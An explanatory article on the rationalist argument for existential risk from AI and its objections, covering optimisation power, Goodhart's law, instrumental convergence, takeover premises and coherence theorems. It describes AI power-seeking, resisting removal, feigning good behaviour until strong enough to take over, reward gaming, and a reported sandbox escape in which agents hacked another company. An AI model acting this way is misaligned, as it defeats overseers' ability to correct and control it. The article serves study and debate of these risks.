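# The rationalist case for existential risk from AI, and the objections from the limits of optimisers and from Knightian uncertainty

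## What do "optimiser", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" mean here?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or will leave people alive but permanently without control of their own future. The best-known argument for taking that possibility seriously comes from the rationalists, a community of writers and researchers that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong. (They are largely unrelated to the philosophical tradition of Descartes, which is also called rationalism.) In brief, they argue that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue some goal very effectively, and would seek resources and protect itself whatever that goal was. It could then destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future without bearing anyone ill will.

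Rationalists care about reasoning well, which for them mostly means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. Their shared reading is the "Sequences", Yudkowsky's essays of the late 2000s, which forum members reread in order in 2012 in the *Rerunning the Sequences* series. The community's main research organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", an idea it traces to 1965.

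### How the argument grew

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could improve on itself again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good was mostly in favour, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and much of the later literature is about that condition.

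Yudkowsky took up the idea in the early 2000s. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out to describe the design of a benevolent AI, and analysed how far its psychology might differ from a human one. By the time of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he thought the name "artificial intelligence" was misleading and "Really Powerful Optimization Process" was more accurate. The new name is half a joke, but it avoids the word "intelligence", which brings to mind a person with human motives. Nothing guarantees that a machine would have those motives. In 2008 he made the case to academic readers in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. Late that year he debated the intelligence explosion with Hanson, an economist and sceptic. MIRI's edition of the exchange runs past 700 pages.

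The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first stated the claim about resources and self-protection in full in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, distinguished two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) that much of the argument now depends on: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and agents with very different goals would still have reason to pursue some of the same means. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the case to general readers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made it again, far more starkly, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list in October 2025.

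Philosophers outside the rationalist community now treat the argument as respectable, though they don't agree on it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky takes extinction to be the default outcome of advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent, and others doubt that the danger is that large. Bales et al. advise reading the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

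As of December 2026, these machines are no longer purely hypothetical. AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. During tests in 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. No publicly known system yet outperforms the best humans at nearly everything. The dispute has also spread beyond online forums. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a 2025 letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, told prospective shareholders that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. Some prominent researchers still reject the idea. Yann LeCun, for example, says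 that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in.

### The vocabulary

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some goal. A satnav is a simple optimiser that compares routes and picks the quickest. The goal is whatever the search uses to score options, and having one does not imply feelings or consciousness.

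Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, offers a practical test for calling a system an optimiser, which is whether thinking about its goal predicts its behaviour better than working through its mechanism. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer, can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make. To predict where billiard balls will stop, by contrast, an observer has to follow every collision. Natural selection also passes the test, although it involves no foresight, and Yudkowsky uses the broader phrase "optimization process" to cover such cases. *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead gives a purely physical definition, under which a system optimises if it tends to move from a wide range of starting points into a small set of end states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

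An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Getting to the beach would be an instrumental goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge, and people file tax returns for instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so.

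Most real choices involve chance and competing aims, and a ranking of outcomes alone will not settle them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference talk, Omohundro supposes that the robot's owners also want it to play draughts. The robot then needs a numerical value for each outcome. Suppose a win at chess is worth 3 to it, a win at draughts 1, and anything else 0. The expected utility of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A chess game that the robot has a 40 per cent chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, while a certain win at draughts has an expected utility of 1, so a robot that maximises expected utility plays chess. If the chess win were worth only 2, the chess game's expected utility would be 0.8 and the robot would play draughts, although the ranking of the outcomes is unchanged.

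A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific work, strategy and persuasion. A chess engine that no human can beat is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. "Intelligence" has a deliberately narrow meaning in this literature. Bostrom defines it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not include wisdom or decency. Bales and colleagues prefer the term "supercapability", because the argument depends only on systems being very good at the tasks that bring power, not on the existence of a single quantity called general intelligence.

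Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The standard example is a boat-racing video game. Bales and colleagues report that the designers wanted an AI that would win races but rewarded it for in-game points, so it learned to steer in circles that kept earning points. The reward was wrong in that case, but misalignment can also appear when the reward is sound. An AI trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, and kept doing so in places where there were no monsters.

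An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed a billion people would not qualify if civilisation later recovered. The definition does cover a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if its founding killed no one.

### Optimisation power in bits

"Very effectively" is a vague phrase to rest an argument on, and in 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a way to make it precise. His idea, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is to ask how small a target the optimiser hit. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimiser's own preferences. Count those at least as good as the outcome it achieved, and divide by the total. Then take the logarithm to base 2 and change the sign:

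optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 outcomes, all equally likely if nobody steers. An optimiser that reaches the best one has hit a target of 1 in 1,024. That takes 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. Reaching any of the top 32 takes only 5 bits, because the target is 32 in 1,024, or 1 in 32.

| Place reached, out of 1,024 | Share of outcomes at least as good | Optimisation power |
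|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 32nd | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| 512th | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024th | 1 | 0 bits |

Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to roughly one in a million. A random pick from the 1,024 averages about 1.4 bits, so a low score is no sign of an optimiser. But a random pick reaches 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries, so a high score is good evidence of one.

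The formula ignores the resources a search uses. A program that spends a century trying every possibility scores the same 10 bits as one that finds the answer directly. Yudkowsky recognised this and reserved the word "intelligence" for a different measure. According to the forum's summary of his *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, it is optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the optimisation that went into building the system. That is why he can call evolution stupid by human standards even though no engineer can build a butterfly. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a LessWrong discussion, one participant complained that exhaustive search would get the highest possible score. Another replied that an AI with one year to act would achieve nothing and score zero if it spent the year on exhaustive search. That reply works for a whole physical system with a deadline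 but, as the person who made it accepted, not for an algorithm considered on its own.

Another example from the same discussion is harder to dismiss. Finding the number that gives 50 when added to 17 is trivial, while finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula can be extremely hard. Yet one can set up the two problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and solving either then counts for the same number of bits.

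The choice of baseline matters just as much. The 10-bit figure above assumes that all outcomes are equally likely if nobody steers. If the best outcome would have happened half the time anyway, reaching it counts as 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) accounts for this by replacing the count with a default probability of doing at least as well, but someone then has to specify the default. One commenter there noted that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that working out the right default is more or less the entire problem.

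A ranking also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If the top 32 outcomes are all nearly equally good, going from 5 bits to 10 improves the result very little. The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* remarks that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is vastly harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Attempts to include utilities have had other problems. With one formula in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, adding a terrible outcome to the list can make the score arbitrarily low, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

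The formula does not cover where the goal comes from. If the ranking is reversed, the outcome that was worth 10 bits is worth none. After any 30 coin flips, one can claim that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it helps to predict what happens next. That is a sensible rule for recognising an optimiser, but it does not establish what goal a trained AI will end up with, and the case for existential risk depends heavily on that. Yudkowsky also grants that nobody can calculate exact values for the vast majority of real-world problems, so "a powerful optimiser" in these debates is only a rough comparison.

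### Two families of objection

A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the further difficulty that intelligence does not help at fair roulette, helps a little at blackjack, and helps enormously at chess. People who raise the objection from the limits of optimisers think the world is, in the respects that matter, much less like chess than the rationalists suppose, because it is too complex and chaotic for any optimiser, however intelligent, to predict and control well enough to overpower humanity.

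Roulette is an example of what the economist Frank Knight called risk, where people can list the outcomes and give each one a well-founded probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but have no sound basis for any probabilities. The other family of objections places the future of AI under Knightian uncertainty and concludes that a figure like Carlsmith's 10 per cent is meaningless. Critics sometimes make both objections at once, which is hard to do consistently, because anyone confident that complexity would defeat a superintelligence has already given the catastrophe a low probability.

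## How does the argument get from optimisation to extinction?

A powerful optimiser is not dangerous merely because it is powerful. Getting from there to human extinction takes several further claims, and no single text sets out an agreed version of them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they have no standard argument to answer, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. Still, most versions draw on the same seven premises:

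1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. An AI capable enough to be dangerous will pursue goals.
3. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Present training methods do not reliably give an AI the goal its developers intend.
5. Survival, resources and control are useful means to almost any final goal (instrumental convergence).
6. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would have a decisive advantage.
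7. Humanity would not get a second try.

The first two premises give us a machine that is stronger than people and is pursuing a goal. Orthogonality means only that we can't count on a sufficiently clever machine to see for itself that it should treat people well. The premise about training makes a bad goal likely. Instrumental convergence then means that even a merely odd goal, such as counting grains of sand, brings the machine into conflict with people over resources and control, and its decisive advantage means that it wins. The last premise rules out engineers' usual method of failing, finding out why and trying again.

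### Stronger than people, and pursuing something

*The Problem*, MIRI's long statement of its position, argues that human intelligence is not a ceiling for AI. Evolution built the human brain under constraints that do not apply to computers. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which can widen only so far before walking suffers, but developers can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Once AI has caught up with people at a task, it has often quickly surpassed them. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

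Go was a favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can practise against itself millions of times. Progress in science or politics may be slower. But the premise requires only that progress does not stop at the human level, and it would be odd if the limits of the human brain were also the limits of engineering. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires less than superintelligence. The machines need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

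MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Large projects rarely go to plan, so completing one requires noticing each obstacle, finding a way round it and persisting. A system that does this reliably will keep steering towards the same result whatever gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish does so on a small scale, changing its plans when its opponent interferes but always playing to win. Developers are also trying to build such systems, because customers will pay for an AI that can finish a long job unsupervised. Whether high capability has to take this form is disputed.

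### Why the goal would be the wrong one

Bostrom's case for orthogonality rests on his narrow definition of intelligence as skill at finding the best plan, which can serve any goal. David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would support this, because a machine could then learn every fact, moral facts included, and still not care. Bostrom does not want to depend on Hume, so he adds that even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a very intelligent system might never acquire them, or might have a desire strong enough to override them. He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still be superb at planning.

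The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that some of them may be hard to build.

Bales and colleagues report a sharper objection from Müller and Cannon, who accept orthogonality for skill at planning but think an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which included reflecting on its own goals. Such an AI, they think, might well abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way, which seems a fair reply. Orthogonality is probably the safest of the seven premises,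 but it establishes little by itself, because an actual AI's goal will come from its training and not from a random draw among possible goals.

MIRI thinks training is a poor way to instil a goal in an AI. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts a vast collection of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and nobody can identify a goal by inspecting the resulting numbers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the process to gardening, since someone can grow a plant by providing water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA.

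"Outer alignment" is the problem of choosing the right thing to reward, which the designers of the boat-racing AI got wrong. "Inner alignment" is the problem of getting a system to pursue that thing rather than something that merely went along with reward during training, as shields did for the AI that kept collecting them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learns to find its way out of mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. It may have learned to look for exits or to look for green arrows. Its training record would be the same either way, and the difference would appear only when someone moved the arrow. The standard large-scale example is natural selection, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who like sex and status and use birth control.

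MIRI regards inner alignment as the deeper problem, because it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI a particular goal, however carefully they choose it. A highly capable AI would probably understand what its developers meant, but that would not be enough. Carlsmith says the difficulty is making the AI pursue the intended goal for its own sake. If researchers used bananas to reward sophisticated agents for good behaviour, the agents might understand good behaviour thoroughly and perform it to get the bananas.

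Some people who worry about this premise do not think it describes existing systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, argues for the claim in its title but also calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If that is right, the premise has to be about what happens when the same methods are applied to much more capable systems.

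### Goodhart's law

If training gets the goal nearly right, that is usually good enough for a weak system. The worry about strong systems comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Carlsmith mentions railway builders who were paid by the mile and so had a reason to lay unnecessary track. Miles of track were a proxy for what the customer wanted, meaning that the two normally go together but don't always.

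An example shows why the amount of optimisation matters. An AI draws plans at random from an enormous pool, scores each one, and carries out the plan with the highest score. For 9,999 plans in every 10,000, the score equals the plan's true value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining plan is overrated, with a score of 200 but a true value of −100. If the AI examines n plans, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, and if there is an overrated plan among them, the AI will choose it.

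| Plans examined | Chance of choosing a cheat | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 109 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 163 | −26 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 200 | −100 |

Searching more plans improves the true value of the chosen plan at first. Beyond about a hundred plans, the score keeps rising because the AI is finding more cheats, but the true value collapses. Yet the correlation between score and true value across the whole pool is above 0.99, so an inspector who checked a hundred plans at random would very probably find nothing wrong. Score and true value diverge only among the very highest-scoring plans, which are the ones a strong optimiser selects. Landing on a cheat takes about 13 bits of optimisation.

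Developers cannot simply rule out the cheats in advance. Carlsmith points out that people value advanced AI for its ability to find solutions they would not have thought of, and that they can't easily check such solutions. Using human approval as the score does not solve the problem. In one experiment he describes, people rated an AI's attempts to grasp an object, and the AI learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

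How bad the outcome is depends on what the cheats are worth. If a cheat had a true value of 60, the strongest search would deliver 60, which is worse than the result of examining ten plans but not a disaster. Goodhart's law alone is therefore a reason to expect a disappointing result, but predicting extinction also requires a reason to think that the highest-scoring plans would be deadly.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that a trained AI would make catastrophic errors. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to a future that repeats one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that someone writing down human values from memory might make such an omission, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but systems that learn faces from data hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace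 also argues that people's values differ, so some distance from any one person's values must be tolerable. This is a good answer to the claim that any error is fatal, but a weaker answer to what the table above shows, because an image generator produces typical faces and does not search billions of images for the one with the highest score.

### From a wrong goal to extinction

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why the highest-scoring plans would be deadly. Bostrom names five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. This can apply even to a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips. Once an AI has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. An AI that maximises expected utility has no reason to stop if using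 those resources has no downside and no other action would serve its goal better.

Carlsmith puts the premise more cautiously. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That is harmful, but it does not threaten humanity unless the AI also tries to gain or keep power, for example by hacking into more computers or resisting its own removal. His hypothesis is that an AI which plans in pursuit of a faulty objective, and understands what power is good for, will by default seek power in ways its designers did not intend. It is an empirical claim and could turn out to be false. Training might produce systems that never consider such plans, though he thinks this would be a delicate thing to arrange when the plans would work and the system is in a position to know it. (Theorems about power-seeking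 address a more abstract version of the question.)

One objection is that most people do not especially want power. Carlsmith answers that few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Much of their restraint comes from the effort it takes to get power, and a highly capable AI might need little effort.

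MIRI gives several reasons to expect that people would die out if they lost power to an AI. The AI could use the matter and energy that people are made of and live on for something else. People might also build a rival superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to remove them. Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might build so much machinery that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI does not expect trade to save people either, since people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

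All this assumes that the AI would win. MIRI asks readers to picture the AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed and do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI grants that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because thinking is only part of the work. But it expects such a mind to plan more, test less, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which are quick to experiment on. The AI could also prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed.

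History supports the claim that an army with much better technology usually wins. It is much less clear how far thinking can advance technology when experiments remain slow, and there is little direct evidence for this part of the premise.

### No second try

Developers make today's AI systems usable through many rounds of failure and correction. MIRI argues that this will not be possible with superintelligence, and that developers will have to solve many of the problems on the "first critical try". An AI with bad goals would have good reason to behave well while it was too weak to take over, so its behaviour then is poor evidence of what it would do later. MIRI compares this to testing whether people would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know that someone is watching. *Contra Collier on IABIED* includes a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that compares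 the task to a college graduate having to build a flawless nuclear reactor at the first attempt.

A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that gradual progress doesn't help, even if each system is only slightly more capable than the last. Before a certain point people can watch their methods fail and learn from it, but after that point "failure kills the observer". However slowly developers reach that point, their methods still have to work beyond it.

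More optimistic researchers think that each generation of AI can help supervise the next, in steps small enough for the old methods to keep working. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* guesses that a takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before superintelligence arrived. Both sides can accept that there will be a first occasion when an AI could take over. They disagree about how much that occasion would differ from earlier ones, and nobody can observe it yet.

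### Four versions compared

Omohundro starts from self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its own software has reason to remove its own irrationalities, and in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks. It would then protect its goals from change, with a few exceptions. For example, it might give itself a taste for revenge to deter attackers. Omohundro concludes that designers must be very careful. Bostrom argues about possible agents in general, without relying on self-improvement. He concludes that nobody should assume that a superintelligence would be benevolent, or that a harmless-sounding goal would make it harmless. He thinks people might manage to build one that valued human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one that only calculated digits of pi.

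MIRI and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares add the premises about training, decisive advantage and the single chance. These premises turn the argument from a warning into a prediction that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

Carlsmith's version also predicts a sequence of events, but a different one. It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

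1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
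4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way and do great damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. Their power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith avoids describing AI as maximising a utility function. His argument does not require unlimited optimisation, an intelligence explosion or a single AI that dominates the world, because many systems could together disempower humanity. That makes it harder to refute by showing that no machine could be all-powerful. But it depends much more on what people do. It requires them to deploy faulty systems and then fail to regain control, even after damage too large to overlook.

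| Premise | Omohundro | Bostrom | MIRI | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ceiling | Assumed | Assumed | Argued | Needed for some tasks only |
| 2. Goals | Assumed, then sharpened by self-improvement | Assumed | Argued | Argued, mainly from usefulness |
| 3. Orthogonality | Taken for granted | Argued | Taken for granted | Taken for granted |
| 4. Training fails | Not argued | Not argued | Argued | Argued |
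| 5. Instrumental convergence | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued, as an empirical claim |
| 6. Decisive advantage | Not argued | A special case | Argued | Many AIs may share it |
| 7. No second try | Not argued | Not argued | Argued | Replaced by a failure to correct |

### Could a model test the argument?

A full experimental test of the argument would mean building the kind of machine that its proponents fear. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether theoretical models could be used to test it instead. They formulate an extreme relative of Goodhart's law, "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", according to which virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. The law applies only at the limit of extreme optimisation, so a person could accept it and still believe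 that no real machine will come near that limit.

The argument they examine has four parts, and all four have to hold:

- **A1.** People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
- **A2.** An AI with an imperfect specification has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take almost anything apart for resources.
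- **A3.** Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
- **A4.** Restrictions on the AI's actions will fail if it is powerful enough.

The argument requires A1, A2 and A3 to be true, along with at least one of the four escape routes, A4.1 to A4.4. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate these routes with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a second robot that the order does not cover, rub out the chalk, or find a trick nobody foresaw.

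A model can test this argument only if it contains the features on which the argument relies. The AI in the model needs more than two actions labelled "help" and "harm", because labelling them that way avoids the difficulty of defining harm. It must be able to alter or dismantle virtually everything around it, some outcome must represent human extinction, and at least one of the escape routes must exist. A crash in the boat-racing game mentioned earlier does not represent extinction. The model must also be a serious attempt at realism. For a rigorous proof, it must be simple enough for an outstanding team of experts to work out the near-optimal strategies. The real world has all the other features but is far too complicated for that. Experts can work out such strategies for simple forms of poker, but nobody could learn much about extinction from those games.

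Kovarik and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that any model with all the necessary features would be too complex to analyse, so current scientific methods might not reveal the danger even if it is real. They allow that researchers might divide the problem into parts and study each one in a manageable model. For now, a simple model is weak evidence, whether the AI in it turns out harmless or deadly.

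### Which premise each objection attacks

According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. These correspond to premises 4, 6 and 7. Evidence from existing AI systems bears mostly on premises 4 and 5.

People who deny that a highly capable AI must behave like an optimiser reject premise 2. Critics of the power-seeking theorems attack premise 5, as do those who think an AI unsure of its own goals or prospects would hold back. The objection from the limits of optimisers targets premise 6. Its supporters can accept that machines will surpass people but deny that this is enough to defeat humanity. If they are right that even a very intelligent AI would make serious mistakes in a complex world, premise 7 is weaker too,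 because a failed takeover might give humanity a second try.

If the objection from Knightian uncertainty is right, all seven premises could still be true, but no one can assign them well-founded probabilities or multiply those probabilities to calculate the risk of catastrophe.

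## Must a highly capable AI behave like an optimiser?

The case for existential risk depends on AI systems pursuing goals. Rationalists have long argued mathematically that highly capable systems will do so, and that they will come to resemble expected-utility maximisers, like the robot choosing between chess and draughts. The argument begins with agents that have inconsistent preferences. Someone can trade with them until they have lost their money and gained nothing.

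### The money pump

Suppose an AI agent buys stock for a warehouse. The agent prefers coffee to tea, cocoa to coffee, and tea to cocoa, and it will pay £1 to swap any load for one it prefers. It starts with a load of tea and £100, and a dealer offers it one swap after another.

| Trade | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | £100 |
| 1 | Tea and £1 | Coffee | £99 |
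| 2 | Coffee and £1 | Cocoa | £98 |
| 3 | Cocoa and £1 | Tea | £97 |

After three trades the agent has its tea back and is £3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again, and after 99 trades the agent has the same tea and £1. Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent preferred each swap to keeping what it had, yet it ends up worse off by its own preferences.

No set of values could produce these choices. If u is the value of each good, the agent's preferences require u(coffee) > u(tea), u(cocoa) > u(coffee) and u(tea) > u(cocoa), which together imply that u(tea) is greater than itself. An agent that ranked the three goods consistently would stop paying once it had its favourite.

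An agent that knew about all 99 trades in advance might refuse the first one. Philosophers have therefore designed more elaborate money pumps that are supposed to work even on such an agent.

An agent that ranks goods consistently may still not be an expected-utility maximiser, because it also has to choose between gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms about "lotteries", which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

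- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The warehouse agent violates this axiom.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same third option into two lotteries does not change which is better. An agent that prefers coffee to tea also prefers a coin flip between coffee and cocoa to a coin flip between tea and cocoa.
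- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The coherence argument combines this theorem with the money pumps. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets it out in three steps. The first is that an agent that does not fit the expected-utility formula is liable to pick a strategy even though another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The second is that a sufficiently advanced AI will not do that. The third concludes that such an AI will fit the formula. Thornley traces the first step to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, and thinks that step is false.

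### An agent that cannot compare

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve money pumps or losses. Some related theorems do, but they don't show that an agent must obey all the axioms to avoid losing money. "Dutch book" theorems show that a bookmaker can sell an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss if the agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they don't limit the agent's preferences. The "complete class theorem" compares better and worse strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The argument that agents must obey the axioms to avoid losses therefore depends on the money pumps themselves, which need their own assumptions.

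Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Completeness rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, where an agent has no preference but isn't indifferent either. For example, someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album could prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg, just as anyone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars would take whichever pot received an eleventh. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap.

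An agent with gaps in its preferences can fall victim to a money pump. Suppose it is offered the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may turn down the offer for a chance at the album. It then has to choose between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference there either, so it may take the egg and end up without the dollar it could have had.

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having passed up the egg and the dollar, the agent will not accept the egg alone, so it takes the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it did not prefer the egg to the album. The policy will never force the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between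 B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy forbids B and leaves only C. Taking C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A when it had the chance.

One reply is that an agent with no preference between two goods will let a dealer swap them in whichever direction suits the dealer. That is true of an agent that ignores earlier offers, but the policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. Other critics say Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too strictly, but this is mostly a dispute about terminology. Without completeness, the original argument is considerably weaker, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives money pumps for all four axioms, assumes completeness when defending the other three.

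So a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, and it would not be an expected-utility maximiser. It might still be dangerous, because an agent with a few gaps could relentlessly pursue everything else it cares about. The agent in the example, for instance, still prefers having the dollar to not having it.

### Any behaviour maximises something

A different objection would apply even if the coherence argument worked. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to the exact history in which the warehouse agent makes its 99 trades, and 0 to every other history. By that standard the agent performed perfectly, even though it spent £99. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced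 AI?* explains that the same method works for any agent. We therefore can't predict anything about how an AI will behave from the fact that it maximises some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The connection appears once we limit what the utility function can be about. johnswentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent in a very simple world, where each action leads to one definite next state and utility depends only on the state of the world at some final time. If the warehouse agent cares only about the stock and cash it ends up with, and prefers more cash, it should have refused every trade and kept its tea and £100. But the limit is an extra assumption that mathematics alone can't justify. Justifying it requires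 a reason to expect that an AI will care about results and not, for example, about following a certain routine.

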